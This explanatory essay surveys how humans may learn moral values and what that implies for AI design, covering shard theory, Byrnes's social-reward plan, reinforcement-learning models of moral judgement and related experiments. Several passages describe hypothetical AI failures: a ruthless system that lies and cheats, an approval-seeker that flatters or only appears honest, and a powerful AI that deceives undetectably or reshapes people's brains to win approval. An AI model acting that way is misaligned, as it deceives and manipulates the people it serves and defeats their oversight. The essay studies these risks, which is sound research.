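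He also thinks the argument about the genome would wrongly rule out hearts. The genome has no access to a finished heart either, yet it builds hearts, because genes that built better ones left more copies. Shard theory's proponents replied that they did not dispute heredity, and that genes probably explain about half the variation in a typical trait. They argued that genes must influence values indirectly, because a fixed circuit cannot easily find a concept inside a learned model. The comparison with the heart does not refute this, because a heart develops in the same place in everyone, whereas the concept of death probably does not occupy the same neurons in different people.

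Byrnes, who joined the discussion, finds the rise with age unsurprising. A girl might have innate drives that would make authoritarian politics appeal to her, but never encounter it during a sheltered childhood. As an adult she meets more people and reads more, so she is more likely to come across ideas that suit her. Byrnes says he does not know what kind of reward could have this effect. When Filan pressed Pope on the similar case of religious observance, Pope suggested that genes might affect how rewarding a person finds awe.

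With these replies, shard theory is compatible with the twin studies largely because it predicts little about their results. The authors say the theory implies no particular level of heritability and probably rules out only extreme genetic determinism. A gene could influence politics through the strength of a reward, the speed of learning or the large-scale wiring of the cortex, and a heritability figure does not distinguish between these routes.

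Another of Miller's criticisms matters more for engineering. He thinks researchers should ask what problem a behaviour solved for our ancestors before asking how the brain could encode it. A trait may depend on experience and still be an evolved adaptation, because the genome can rely on things every child will encounter, such as gravity or the regularities of social life. If many moral traits are like this, AI designers would have to copy more than a few rewards, and some of these traits may develop only in the surroundings in which they evolved.

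### Evolution or a lifetime as the analogy for training

Some AI safety researchers compare training an AI to evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that led to more descendants, but it produced people who use contraception. By analogy, training an AI for one objective may produce a system that pursues another.

Pope thinks training an AI is more like a human lifetime than like evolution. Training changes a network's weights much as experience changes the connections in a brain, whereas selection changes genomes, which then build brains that learn. On this comparison, the relevant evidence is that human reward circuits fairly reliably produce people who care about their friends.

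Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, makes a similar argument about sudden jumps in ability. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical point at which an AI's abilities quickly outgrow the methods that kept it aligned. People who expect it often cite human civilisation, which appeared very quickly on an evolutionary timescale. Pope replies that this jump had a cause peculiar to evolution. The animals of one generation together take many billions of learning steps, but what they learn is lost when they die. Human culture let people pass some of their learning to the next generation, which was an enormous gain in efficiency. AI developers can't make the same gain, because their models already learn from what earlier people wrote down.

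Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, notes that this means the human case is not evidence for anyone's prediction, including Pope's. Pope accepts this, and explained in the discussion of the *Response* that two cases can look alike but have completely different causes, and that the outcome of one then doesn't help predict the other.

But his account of the human jump is open to question. Many animals pass on more than genes. Parents teach their young, and beavers leave dams to their descendants. If animals had long been evolving ways to transmit what they learn, culture looks less like the sudden removal of an obstacle. Natural selection differs from training on a fixed set of answers because what counts as fitness keeps changing, but it somewhat resembles reinforcement learning against opponents who also improve.

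A human lifetime seems a closer analogy than evolution for which values a given set of rewards will produce. But the analogy rests on an assumption that favours Pope, because human reward circuits have been through millions of years of selection, which tended to remove circuits that produced hopeless social partners. A developer's first reward function has not been through that selection. When developers try several designs and keep the ones that seem to work, they are doing something like selection, so the contraception example becomes relevant again.

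### Sympathy, approval and their opposites

Byrnes has tried to work out what the innate social rewards are. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) summarises the four he thinks matter most, which he believes come from closely related circuits. They differ in whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you.

| | The other person has a feeling | The other person has a feeling about you |
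|---|---|---|
| Friend | **Sympathy Reward:** their pleasure is rewarding and their distress unpleasant | **Approval Reward:** their good opinion is rewarding and their bad opinion unpleasant |
| Enemy | **Schadenfreude Reward:** their distress is rewarding | **Provocation Reward:** their anger at you is rewarding |

"Friend" here includes anyone a person likes or admires. Byrnes points out that most people would be more pleased to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thought highly of them than that an obscure official did, even if the official could help their careers more. Children also want admiration from an early age, often when it brings them no other benefit. He takes both observations as signs that the desire for admiration is innate and not just a learned way of getting favours. But children depend on adults' goodwill from birth, so they might learn very early to want it.

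Approval Reward is supposed to lead to pride in several steps. A boy tells the truth, his friends are pleased with him, and he finds this rewarding. Soon he gets some of the same feeling by imagining their reaction when they are not there. The imagined audience becomes part of how he sees himself, so he is proud of being honest and uncomfortable telling a lie that nobody could discover. He picks up other norms the same way, because the people he admires approve of those who follow them.

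Approval Reward would supply the psychological mechanism that the theory of partner choice leaves largely unexplained. It would also explain some of the nastier features of human morality, because it makes people seek status and follow whatever norms their friends hold, good or bad.

### A reward function for brain-like AI

Byrnes wants to use these drives as a starting point for AI. His plan assumes an AI design that does not yet exist. In his scenario, somebody has discovered how the human cortex produces intelligence and built an AI on the same principles. It learns from rewards and plans by predicting consequences, and its programmers can give it any reward function they like. So far it is ruthless, and will lie and cheat to achieve its goals. Other groups are a few months or at most a couple of years behind, attempts to stop development have failed, and the programmers ask Byrnes which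 reward function to write.

He would copy only some human drives, leaving out Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward. He also suggests that the setting that marks people as friends or enemies stay permanently on "friend". An AI without spite could still oppose a bully out of sympathy for the victim. He sees no use for many other human drives, including lust, play and the desire to be feared. However, an AI with no spite at all might be unable to simulate a spiteful person's feelings, so it might need a little, perhaps only during training.

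Sympathy Reward alone is not enough, because an AI that wanted only to increase pleasure and reduce distress might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. Byrnes relies on Approval Reward to counteract this, since Approval Reward can lead to pride in being honest and in respecting what other people want.

Programmers would need three things to build the two rewards. The first is a set of concepts for human emotions inside the AI, with labels that the reward code can read. Programmers could give the AI human-like emotions of its own, or let it learn about emotions by watching people and then search its network for the relevant concepts. Byrnes leans towards the second approach. He doubts that anyone could write the concepts by hand, because a concept like embarrassment consists mostly of connections to faces, voices and situations, which have to be learned. All these methods would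 benefit from a full theory of human emotions, which nobody has.

Next, the AI has to use these concepts when it encounters people. Byrnes would reward it for paying attention to them, and use ordinary machine learning to detect faces and speech. Finally, its thoughts about people's feelings have to trigger the rewards. Watching videos could be enough for sympathy, but approval requires live conversation, since the people in a video are not thinking about the AI. The programmers could choose whose approval counts.

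### Two ways to become proud of a virtue

An AI with Approval Reward would come to take pride in something, and the plan's success depends on what that is. Byrnes describes two routes to pride, using the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. In the person-first route, Bob's friends admire people who know about wine, so he learns about it and enjoys their approval. In the desire-first route, Bob starts out loving wine, comes to admire others who share his enthusiasm, and then takes pride in being the sort of person he admires.

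The person-first route would probably produce a flatterer, although it seems the obvious one for AI. The programmers could choose someone decent, say Hugh, and make his approval rewarding. The AI would then learn from every occasion on which Hugh approved of it. Only some of these would involve honesty, but all of them would involve Hugh's approval. Byrnes also expects that an AI would learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, because appearances affect people's reactions more immediately.

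Byrnes therefore prefers the desire-first route, starting from a dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding. Almost any capable AI would avoid confusion because it gets in the way of other goals, so the drive seems to have little to do with ethics. But he thinks that in some people it grows into pride in being honest and clear with others, and he cites his own scrupulousness as an example. He hopes for an AI that is a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" and would study the dangers of more powerful AI, tell people what it concluded, and keep arguing when it thought they were wrong.

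This part of the plan has the least support. Byrnes is still unsure how the desire-first route works in the brain. Plenty of people love understanding things without being especially honest about them, and one researcher's account of his own character cannot show how often a love of understanding leads to honesty. Byrnes calls the plan his favourite, though he expects it to fail, and he admits that nobody would design such a roundabout system from scratch. He is still encouraged that the human example led him to an idea he would never have had otherwise, because there may be simpler ideas of the same kind.

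### How the plan could fail

The AI might care about the wrong things. It might be as indifferent to people as people are to bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Human sympathy responds to faces, voices and ways of moving. These cues reliably include family members and exclude bacteria, but people differ about flies and bees, and may change their minds when their friends do. Byrnes proposes tuning the AI's detectors to respond to people specifically and not to animals. He expects animals to do well anyway, because people mostly want them to when it requires no sacrifice. Their treatment would then depend on current human opinion, and people have often accepted cruelty to animals when the alternative was expensive.

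A more fundamental objection is that virtue may depend on the risk of getting caught. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures someone finding out and feels ashamed. A sufficiently powerful AI could make plans that nobody would ever discover, so imagining discovery might no longer deter it. If it still craved approval, it could alter people's brains to make them adore it. On this view, approval keeps people cooperative only while they have similar amounts of power and can shame one another. Partner choice has the same weakness when one side no longer needs the other.

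Byrnes replies that people can feel pride without anyone's actual approval. Some care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and a cartoon character can't be brainwashed into approving. He found that his own fear of lying remained even when the other person would hardly mind, whereas he readily annoys people by disagreeing when he is sure he is right. So the fear seemed to concern his self-image more than other people's reactions. But people with unchecked power do often become worse, which suggests that they may need occasional reminders from people who can object if their pride is to keep them virtuous. Byrnes mentions Lee Kuan Yew, the long-serving leader of Singapore, as someone who stayed fairly level-headed, though Lee did not have absolute power. Byrnes concludes that some virtuous motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they form in the right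 way. He hopes the desire-first route is one such way, although no one has observed how human motives hold up under as much power as he has in mind.

Even an AI with sincere virtues would also want certain outcomes, and that desire might gradually outweigh its virtues. The AI might nudge social norms towards a world of drugged bliss over many years, without ever breaking the norms of the day. Byrnes answers that an intelligent AI would notice what it was doing, and that its pride could extend to the kind of influence it had on the future. He also argues that a very strong Sympathy Reward would overwhelm everything else and a very weak one would do nothing, so some strength in between should have an effect without taking over. This makes a workable balance plausible, though he calls finding the right strength an open question. The programmers might have to find it without knowing how the AI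 would behave once it became much more powerful.

The remaining problems are dilemmas about whether an AI's reactions and values should keep changing. Byrnes calls the first the visceral reaction updating dilemma. If human labels of honest and dishonest conduct keep training the AI's gut reactions, new technology will eventually create situations in which the labels no longer match what people meant by them, and the AI will learn the mismatch. If the training stops, the AI will still learn about the world, and its old reactions will be attached to concepts whose meaning has shifted. His value drift dilemma is similar. An AI whose values can change might one day approve of torture, but locking in today's values would prevent moral progress and leave the AI with rules that break down in a very different world.

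In both cases he tentatively chooses to allow change, as people do now. An AI with good values could use foresight to protect those it considers important. An AI that mostly gives advice could work on these problems before the world changes much, although philosophical argument alone might unsettle its concepts. But foresight helps only if the AI's values are good when the process starts. Human values also change under conditions an AI might not share, since people have to live with others who disagree with them and no single person decides the outcome.

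### Self-other overlap in existing models

Nobody can yet test Byrnes's plan, but researchers have tried a related idea on language models. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) trained models to process statements about themselves and statements about others more similarly. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed mainly in whether they concerned the model or another party, then fine-tuned the model to reduce the difference between its internal activity on the two. Their inspiration was neuroscientific work on empathy, which has found overlap between how people represent their own feelings and those of others.

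In the main test, a potential burglar asks the model which of two rooms to go to. One room contains a valuable object and the other a cheap one, and the researchers counted recommending the room with the cheap object as deceptive. The fine-tuning reduced deceptive answers from 73.6% to 17.2% in Mistral 7B, a small model, with no measured loss of general ability. It reduced them from 100% to 9.3% in Gemma 2 27B and from 100% to 2.7% in a 78-billion-parameter model, with a small loss of ability.

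These are large effects from a simple intervention, but the test is a strange measure of good conduct, because many people would think it right to mislead a burglar. The models may have become more honest, or just more likely to name the room with the valuable object. A useful assistant also has to distinguish itself from other people, for instance by remembering that a user does not know what it knows, so there is probably a limit to how much overlap is desirable.

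If Byrnes is right about the brain, overlap only gives the steering system information about what another person feels, and a separate circuit determines whether that feeling is rewarding. The experiment increased the overlap but added no reward for anyone's welfare, so it could not show whether the models had come to care about the people in the prompts.

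## Learning right and wrong from reward and punishment

An innate drive can make a child find another child's tears unpleasant, but which actions the child comes to avoid depends on how the child learns from that feeling. Psychologists and neuroscientists distinguish two methods of learning from reward, and some think the difference between them explains why people's moral judgements so often look inconsistent.

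In model-free learning, the learner stores a value for each action and corrects it after every result:

*Q*(*a*) ← *Q*(*a*) + α(*r* − *Q*(*a*))

Here *Q*(*a*) is the stored value of action *a*, *r* is the reward that followed it, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The difference in brackets is the prediction error, which is how much better or worse the reward was than the stored value. Suppose a child with a learning rate of 0.2 receives a punishment worth −10 each time they hit another child. The value of hitting starts at 0 and falls to −2, then −3.6, then −4.88. Each punishment moves the value a fifth of the remaining distance to −10, so the early ones have the most effect. The child becomes averse to hitting without having to remember the punishments or understand the reason for them.

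An action's value depends on its context. Crockett points out in *Models of morality* (2013) that pushing a door usually has good results, while pushing a person usually has bad ones.

In model-based learning, the learner builds up a model of what leads to what and uses it to predict the results of each action. The value of an action is then the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added together:

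*V*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*)

If the child expects hitting to have a 90% chance of ending in tears and a scolding (−10) and a 10% chance of winning a toy (+5), the value of hitting is 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 5 = −8.5. If the other child then puts on a padded suit for a game of knights, the probabilities change, and so does the value, immediately. A stored value of −4.88 would rise only after several harmless blows. But prediction is slow because the possible futures multiply with each further step, while looking up a stored value is always quick.

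Experiments on rats can separate the two methods. *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?* (Ayars, 2016) describes one in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food and then ate until they no longer wanted any. Rats with brain damage that kept the model-based system from guiding their behaviour went on pressing the lever, because pressing had been rewarded before and they didn't connect it to the food they no longer wanted.

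### The footbridge and the switch

In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can turn a switch to divert it onto another track, where it will kill one person. In another version, the bystander can stop the trolley by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Most people think it permissible to turn the switch, but about 90% think it wrong to push the man, although both actions kill one person to save five. Philosophers call the refusal to push deontological, because it treats an action as wrong whatever its results. They call the willingness to push utilitarian or consequentialist.

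An older explanation is that pushing someone causes an emotional reaction that overrides calculation. The psychologist Fiery Cushman argued in 2013 that this wrongly separates emotion from calculation, because the calculation involves feeling too. People think it *better* to save five, as well as noticing that five is more than one. In Cushman's theory, which Ayars sets out in detail, both sides of the conflict involve value, but one attaches it to outcomes and the other to actions. The model-based system predicts one death or five and gives the outcome with fewer deaths a higher value in both versions. The model-free system values the action itself according to how it has turned out in the past, and pushing people has usually led to distress and punishment, while turning switches has not.

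The simplest way to combine the two values is a weighted average. Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues, in *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, write it as

*Q*(total) = *w* × *Q*(model-based) + (1 − *w*) × *Q*(model-free),

where *w* is the weight a person gives to prediction. If each death counts as −1, pushing has a stored value of −10 and *w* is one half, the trolley problem comes out like this:

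| | Model-based value | Model-free value | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −10 | −5.5 |
| Turn the switch | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 | −2.5 |

This person turns the switch but does not push. The numbers are invented, and a person whose stored value for pushing was only −2 would push as well. So the theory can accommodate the minority who are willing to push, but it needs independent evidence that such stored values exist and affect moral judgement.

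Cushman had two main pieces of evidence. In one experiment, he and his colleagues asked people to smack a baby doll against a table and to point a fake gun at an experimenter. The participants' blood vessels narrowed, a sign of aversion, even though they knew nobody would get hurt. Performing these actions also affected people more than watching someone else perform them, which suggests they were reacting to the action itself and not just imagining a harmful result.

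The other study used separate questionnaires to measure aversion to harmless actions that look harmful, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, and aversion to bad outcomes, such as seeing a footballer break a leg. Only aversion to the actions predicted deontological answers to moral dilemmas. Ayars notes that this is only a correlation. People may dislike using a stage knife because they already have a firm rule against killing.

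### A third system

Crockett published a very similar theory in the same year and added a Pavlovian system, which makes people approach whatever they expect to be pleasant and hold back from whatever they expect to be unpleasant. People can learn what to expect, but the reactions themselves are fixed, like reflexes. Holding back is usually sensible when some of the available actions might end badly. The thought of a man screaming as he falls could therefore make someone reluctant to act, even if that person had never been punished for pushing anybody. Crockett describes the three systems as experts who each vote for an action.

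The third vote helps explain people's judgments about a version of the trolley problem in which the bystander uses a switch to open a trapdoor and drop the heavy man onto the track. People accept this more readily than pushing him. Crockett suggests this is because turning a switch has had better results in the past than pushing, and brings fewer gruesome details to mind.

But people judge the trapdoor more harshly than diverting the trolley onto a side track where the man is standing. Both involve a switch and kill one person to save five, so the record of the action cannot explain the difference. The man's death is the means of saving the others in the trapdoor case, but only a side effect in the side-track case.

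Crockett suggests that people plan by searching a tree of possible events, and that the Pavlovian system prunes the tree by cutting off the search when it reaches something horrible. Suppose each life saved counts as +1 and each death as −1. A full search gives 5 − 1 = 4 in both cases. On the side track, the death and the rescue are on separate branches, so pruning the death leaves 5. With the trapdoor, the rescue comes after the death on the same branch, so pruning removes both and leaves 0. (Crockett expects pruning to reduce the weight of these outcomes, not necessarily to remove them completely.)

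Some findings about the brain fit this theory. Patients with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, which seems to combine model-based and model-free values, are less likely to give deontological answers in cases like the footbridge dilemma. Raising serotonin function, which researchers have linked to Pavlovian reactions, makes such answers more common. So does stress, which shifts control from model-based to model-free systems. However, the older theory of emotion against calculation could also explain much of this, so the findings are stronger evidence that moral judgment involves distinct processes than that those processes are the ones this theory proposes.

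Crockett also suggests how people could acquire a stored value for something they have never done. Watching other people may be enough. The model-based system may also train the model-free one by simulating an action and its consequences, then using the simulated result to update the stored value. A child warned about knives could become averse to stabbing this way. If so, model-free values can reflect instruction and reasoning as well as experience, which makes the theory more plausible but harder to test.

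### From aversion to condemnation

Ayars argues that aversion is not enough for moral condemnation. In Ayars's example, Sam has coffee at the same café every morning, until one day an armed robber threatens the customers. The prediction error is huge, and Sam may never want to go to a café again, but he won't think it wrong for other people to go. The people who smacked the doll presumably did not think they had done anything wrong either, although their bodies reacted as if they had. Ayars thinks people must also recognise that an action breaks a moral rule.

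She next objects that if stored values cause the judgement, people with different experiences should judge differently. Boys fight more than girls and watch more violence, and poor people are exposed to more violence than rich people. But in an online study of 8,778 volunteers, the only difference between the sexes was that men gave slightly more utilitarian answers, and culture, religion and education made little or no difference. Children as young as three condemn the pushing. People also object just as much when the bystander uses a long pole, although few can have seen anyone harmed that way.

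The learning formula supports a partial reply. With a learning rate of 0.2 and punishments of −10, the value of pushing is about −8.9 after ten punishments and −9.9 after twenty, so a child punished ten times and one punished twenty times could end up with nearly the same value. Ayars considers a similar reply, that a small amount of unavoidable experience is enough, and asks for evidence of it. The reply would not cover differences in severity, because if a child's punishments were worth only −5, the value would never fall below −5. The comparisons she cites are between large groups that differ in many ways. A better test would measure individuals' histories together with their judgements.

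Ayars also doubts Cushman's explanation of means and side effects. Cushman proposed that the model-free system can attach a value to choosing a goal, and that choosing "harm a person" has led to worse results than choosing "divert a train". But the person who diverts the train also knowingly harms someone. So Cushman has to show either that model-free learning ignores harms that people foresee but do not intend, or that intended harm usually has worse results for the person who does it, and neither is obvious. Adults also scold a child who, for example, grabs a toy from a shelf knowing that everything else on it will fall and break. Crockett's account mostly avoids this problem because pruning doesn't depend on a history of punishment.

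Ayars does not consider her objections "knock-down", and they leave room for a more modest theory. People may recognise that pushing the man breaks a rule against intentionally harming others, while a learned aversion to pushing gives the rule its force. This would fit a finding that pushing with one's own strength makes a killing seem worse only if the killing is intentional. But the modest theory loses part of the original's appeal, which was that it needed only simple learning processes that everyone accepts, because it also has to explain how people come to know moral rules. An engineer who copied only the learning formula might build a machine that avoids pushing people as Sam avoids cafés, from a learned aversion without a moral rule.

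### How people learn to avoid hurting someone

In *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020) studied people as they learned, whereas the trolley problem reveals what adults think after years of learning. They analysed data from 36 people, who each played up to 272 rounds of a game in a brain scanner. In some blocks of rounds, the player's choices could lead to painful electric shocks for the player, and in others for a stranger. The researchers delivered a tenth of the accumulated shocks at the end.

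In each round, players first chose between two pictures. Each picture led to its own coloured zone about 70% of the time and to the other picture's zone about 30% of the time. Players then chose between two more pictures in the zone they reached, and a shock sometimes followed.

The two kinds of learner respond differently to rare transitions. Suppose a player chooses the left picture, lands by bad luck in the zone that usually follows the right one, and causes a shock. A purely model-free learner will avoid the left picture next time, because pain followed it. A model-based learner will choose it again, because it is still the best way to avoid that zone.

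The players used both methods, but they relied more on model-based learning when protecting themselves (an average weight of 0.55) than when protecting the stranger (0.45). The difference came mainly from rounds after a shock: players were more likely to abandon a choice that had hurt the stranger, even if it had led to the shock only by chance. Lockwood and colleagues suggest that people may avoid potentially harmful actions automatically as a default. Players who did this most also tended to reject harming an innocent person to help several others (a correlation of 0.37), as Cushman and Crockett would expect.

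The difference in weights is modest, and neither method led to fewer shocks in this game, so relying on habit did not harm the stranger. Players responded no faster when choosing for the stranger and treated painless outcomes the same way for both, which is evidence against the explanation that people just make less effort for strangers. One exploratory result does not fit the theory well. People who showed more model-free learning for the stranger gave more weight to the suffering an action caused when judging it, but not to how unpleasant it would be to perform. Model-free learning does respond to recent outcomes, so a person who relies on it does not necessarily judge actions apart from their results.

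### Money for oneself against pain for someone else

In Lockwood's game, players had no reason to want anyone to get a shock. In *Neuro-computational mechanisms and individual biases in action-outcome learning under moral conflict*, Fornari, Ioumpa and colleagues (2023) paired painful shocks with larger payments. Participants repeatedly chose between two symbols and had to learn what each led to. One symbol had an 80% chance of giving them a larger payment and an 80% chance of giving another person a painful shock to the hand. The other usually led to a smaller payment and a painless shock. After each choice, participants saw a video of the other person's face.

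People differed widely in what they learned to choose. Of 79 online participants, 29 came to prefer the considerate symbol, 24 came to prefer the lucrative one, and 26 showed no clear preference. In a second group of 27, who did the task in a brain scanner, 13 preferred the considerate symbol and only 3 the lucrative one.

The researchers wanted to know whether people combine money and pain into a single value as they learn. On the simplest account, each result produces one reward,

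*r* = *w* × money + (1 − *w*) × shock,

where a painful shock counts as negative and *w* now stands for how much a person cares about the money. The learner stores the average of *r* for each symbol and forgets how it was made up. Alternatively, people might keep separate expectations about the money and the pain.

To find out, the researchers sometimes announced after ten rounds that there would be no more payments, or no more shocks. When the outcome people cared about most was removed, they changed their choices immediately, before seeing any new results. Someone with only a combined value for each symbol would have kept choosing as before, so people had kept track of payments and shocks separately.

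But they switched only partway, choosing each symbol about half the time, as if they had learned less about the outcome they cared less about. When asked for the probabilities directly, people who preferred the considerate symbol were more accurate about the shocks, and those who preferred the lucrative one were more accurate about the money. The best model therefore had separate expectations for shocks and money, each scaled by how much the person cared about that outcome. For people in the scanner, the weight the model assigned them also predicted how much of their own money they gave up to reduce a victim's pain in another task.

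In the scans, a network of brain regions that responds to seeing others in pain also responded to whether a shock was worse than expected. There was no sign that this response depended on how much a person cared about the money. Part of the response in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in valuing things, did depend on how much they cared about it. The analysis included 25 people, few of whom preferred the money, so it could have missed a weaker relationship in the pain regions. Still, the result agrees with Byrnes's view that sensing another person's pain and caring about it are separate.

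Programmers usually give a learning system a single number as its reward. If that number already combines profit with harm to others, then unlike these participants, a model-free system trained on it cannot separate the two when circumstances change.

### Learning when to trust a rule

People may also learn from experience which *method* of moral thinking to use. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025) tested this in four experiments with 2,328 participants. Each participant faced 13 realistic dilemmas, such as whether to buy stolen financial records in order to convict tax evaders. In each, a moral rule favoured one option and a simple comparison of costs and benefits favoured the other. After every choice, participants read about the outcome. For half of them, cost-benefit reasoning always turned out well and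 following the rule always badly, and for the other half it was the reverse.

In the first experiment, when cost-benefit reasoning led to good outcomes, the share of people choosing the cost-benefit option rose from 51.8% in the first dilemma to 68.2% in the last. When following rules led to good outcomes, that share fell from 55.7% to 44.3%. The actions differed each time, and the rule sometimes required acting and sometimes required doing nothing, so participants could not succeed by repeating one kind of behaviour.

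Maier and colleagues explain this with the same learning formula, but *a* now stands for a strategy, such as "follow the rule", and *r* is the person's own judgement of how right the decision was. They also tried a model-based version, in which people estimate how likely each strategy is to turn out well. For example, someone who starts with no opinion and sees a strategy succeed four times and fail once might put its chance of success at about 71%. This version described the choices of more people, though the experiments were not designed to distinguish the two versions.

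Not everyone learned about strategies. In the second experiment, strategy learning best explained the behavior of 89% of participants when cost-benefit reasoning led to good outcomes, but only 28% when following rules did. Most of the others in the rules group seemed to learn whether to act or to do nothing. Maier and colleagues suggest that this difference arises because cost-benefit reasoning is a single method, whereas "follow the rules" covers many separate rules, so seeing "do not kill" succeed may not make people more confident in "tell the truth".

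Those who did learn about strategies applied what they learned to new situations. In the last experiment, they answered questions and made donation decisions about two hours later, on average, in what seemed to be an unrelated study by other researchers. People who had seen cost-benefit reasoning succeed were more willing to accept harm for a greater good. They also gave more to charities that support animal testing or deliberately infecting volunteers to speed up vaccine research. The effect on donations was small, and in the third experiment it was not detectable in the full sample, only among participants who had learned about strategies.

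Reward can strengthen a general way of deciding, which the learner then applies to cases it has never seen. This matters for the hope that copying a human process would help an AI in unfamiliar situations. But the conditions in the experiment were unusually favourable, because one strategy was always right and the results were immediate and clear. Outside the laboratory, the results of a moral decision may take years to appear or never become known.

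Tahmasebi and colleagues later designed a task to separate the two kinds of learning about strategies. In 125 rounds, 130 people directed a runaway wagon full of pathogens towards either a city's water reservoir or a closed track where a colleague was working. The reservoir option followed the rules against killing and against using a closed track, but it risked infecting about 100 people with a disease that kills 2% of its victims. The closed track risked only the colleague. A faulty computer sent the wagon the wrong way 30% of the time, which did the same job as the rare transitions in Lockwood's game. The model-based value of choosing the closed track was therefore

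0.7 × (value of the wagon reaching the colleague) + 0.3 × (value of it reaching the reservoir).

Participants used both methods, giving the model-based one an average weight of 45%. But they repeated their previous choice nearly nine times out of ten regardless of what had happened, so the effects of learning were small. Since the dilemma never changed, they may have learned about a particular track rather than a strategy.

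Feedback can even teach people arbitrary moral rules. *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'* describes an experiment in which, within 30 rounds of being told which responses were right, people learned rules unconnected to any moral strategy they already had. This flexibility lets people adapt to new circumstances, but it also makes what they learn depend heavily on who gives the feedback.

### Moral rewards for machines

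*Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment* (2023) points out that moral preferences have many dimensions, so it is often impossible to collect a set of examples with clearly correct answers. A machine trained with moral rewards does not need such examples because it learns from the results of its actions. However, the reward must measure how morally good those results are, and it may be just as hard to provide as the examples.

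Maier, Cheung and Lieder, who later ran the experiments on rules and cost-benefit reasoning, made an early proposal in a paper for a 2023 workshop on AI and moral philosophy. They designed a system that learns how much weight to give each of these two strategies. They argued that human moral decisions are often robust partly because people can rely on both, and suggested that the same design could make AI decisions safer. In a large online experiment, the system's learning resembled people's, which was evidence that it described human learning, but its use in AI remained a suggestion.

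Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) put moral rewards into a language model in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*. They used the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, the rewards look like this:

| The agent's move | The partner's move | The agent's own payoff | Sum of both payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 6 |
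| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 4 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 4 | 4 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 2 |

An agent rewarded only with its own payoff does better in any single round by defecting, whatever its partner does. The researchers' utilitarian reward is the sum of both payoffs, which makes cooperating better in every case. Their deontological reward penalizes defecting against a partner who cooperated in the previous round, and is zero otherwise.

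Researchers fine-tuned a small version of Google's Gemma 2 model by reinforcement learning, and it learned to behave as the moral rewards required. A model first trained to be selfish could unlearn this when they switched to a moral reward. Some strategies also carried over to other simple two-player games.

The two rewards produce different moralities, each with gaps. An agent that maximises the sum should keep cooperating with a partner who always defects, because this yields a total of 4 rather than 2, even though the agent itself gets nothing. In a population where agents choose their partners, defectors could seek it out and exploit it. The deontological agent is not rewarded for this, but it earns zero for either move against a partner who has just defected, so its reward gives it no incentive to restore cooperation.

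Transfer from one such game to another is also a small step, because the new games still have two players, two moves and known payoffs, and the model never has to work out whether anyone is being harmed. In ordinary life, recognising a betrayal is often the hard part. A business partner who withholds information may be cheating, keeping someone else's secret or simply forgetful, and a reward for avoiding betrayal is no use until something can tell these cases apart.

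Language models without this special training do not reliably act morally when doing so lowers their payoff. Backmann and colleagues (2025) tested a range of models in MORALSIM, a set of simulations introduced in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*. The models played the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a common pot. The researchers placed both games in stories where the more profitable choice also violated a moral norm. No model behaved morally throughout, and models differed widely in how often they did. Their behaviour also varied with the game, the story, the opponent's conduct and whether they risked being eliminated.

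Newer models have since replaced these, so the results may not describe current ones. Ordinary fine-tuning had taught the models to give acceptable answers to many moral questions, but the results show that it had not made them act consistently when acting well meant giving something up. Moral rewards would be a natural remedy to try, and MORALSIM's stories would be a harder test of transfer than another abstract game.

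Even if that worked, the moral content would have come from the experimenters. Tennant and colleagues decided that betraying a cooperator deserved a penalty, or that both players' payoffs should count equally, and wrote this into the reward. The model then learned by trial and error to earn that reward. Such experiments copy the human learning rule but leave out whatever makes betrayal feel bad to people, whether innate drives, other people's reactions or both. They are close to output-based training in that people do the moral thinking, though the model receives a score instead of a list of verdicts.

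Knoks and Slavkovik observe in *Metanormative Theory for RL Based Moral Agents* that researchers increasingly use reinforcement learning to build ethical agents while setting moral philosophy aside. But choosing whether to reward an agent for the sum of the payoffs or penalize it for betrayal means taking a side in the dispute between utilitarians and deontologists, and the learning formula works equally well with either.

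Designers who took the reward from people instead of writing it by hand would still have to make the choice. Fornari and colleagues' participants all had human brains and upbringings, yet 24 of the 79 who took part online learned to prefer the symbol that paid them more and hurt somebody else.

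## Moral development in childhood, and proposals to raise AI models

How well a machine could be raised like a child depends partly on how much of children's morality is innate. If babies already prefer good conduct to bad, parents only have to build on that preference, and the same lessons may produce a different result in a network that starts without it. If children learn nearly all of their morality, the right lessons might be enough to teach it to a network too.

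### Do babies prefer helpers?

The best-known evidence that babies bring a lot to moral development comes from an experiment that Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom published in 2007. Babies aged six and ten months watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill and fail. Sometimes another shape pushed it up from below, and sometimes a third shape pushed it back down. An experimenter then offered the baby a choice between the helper and the hinderer. All 12 of the six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. When the object on the hill had no eyes and never moved by itself, babies showed no preference, so they did not seem to be choosing a shape just because it pushed upward.

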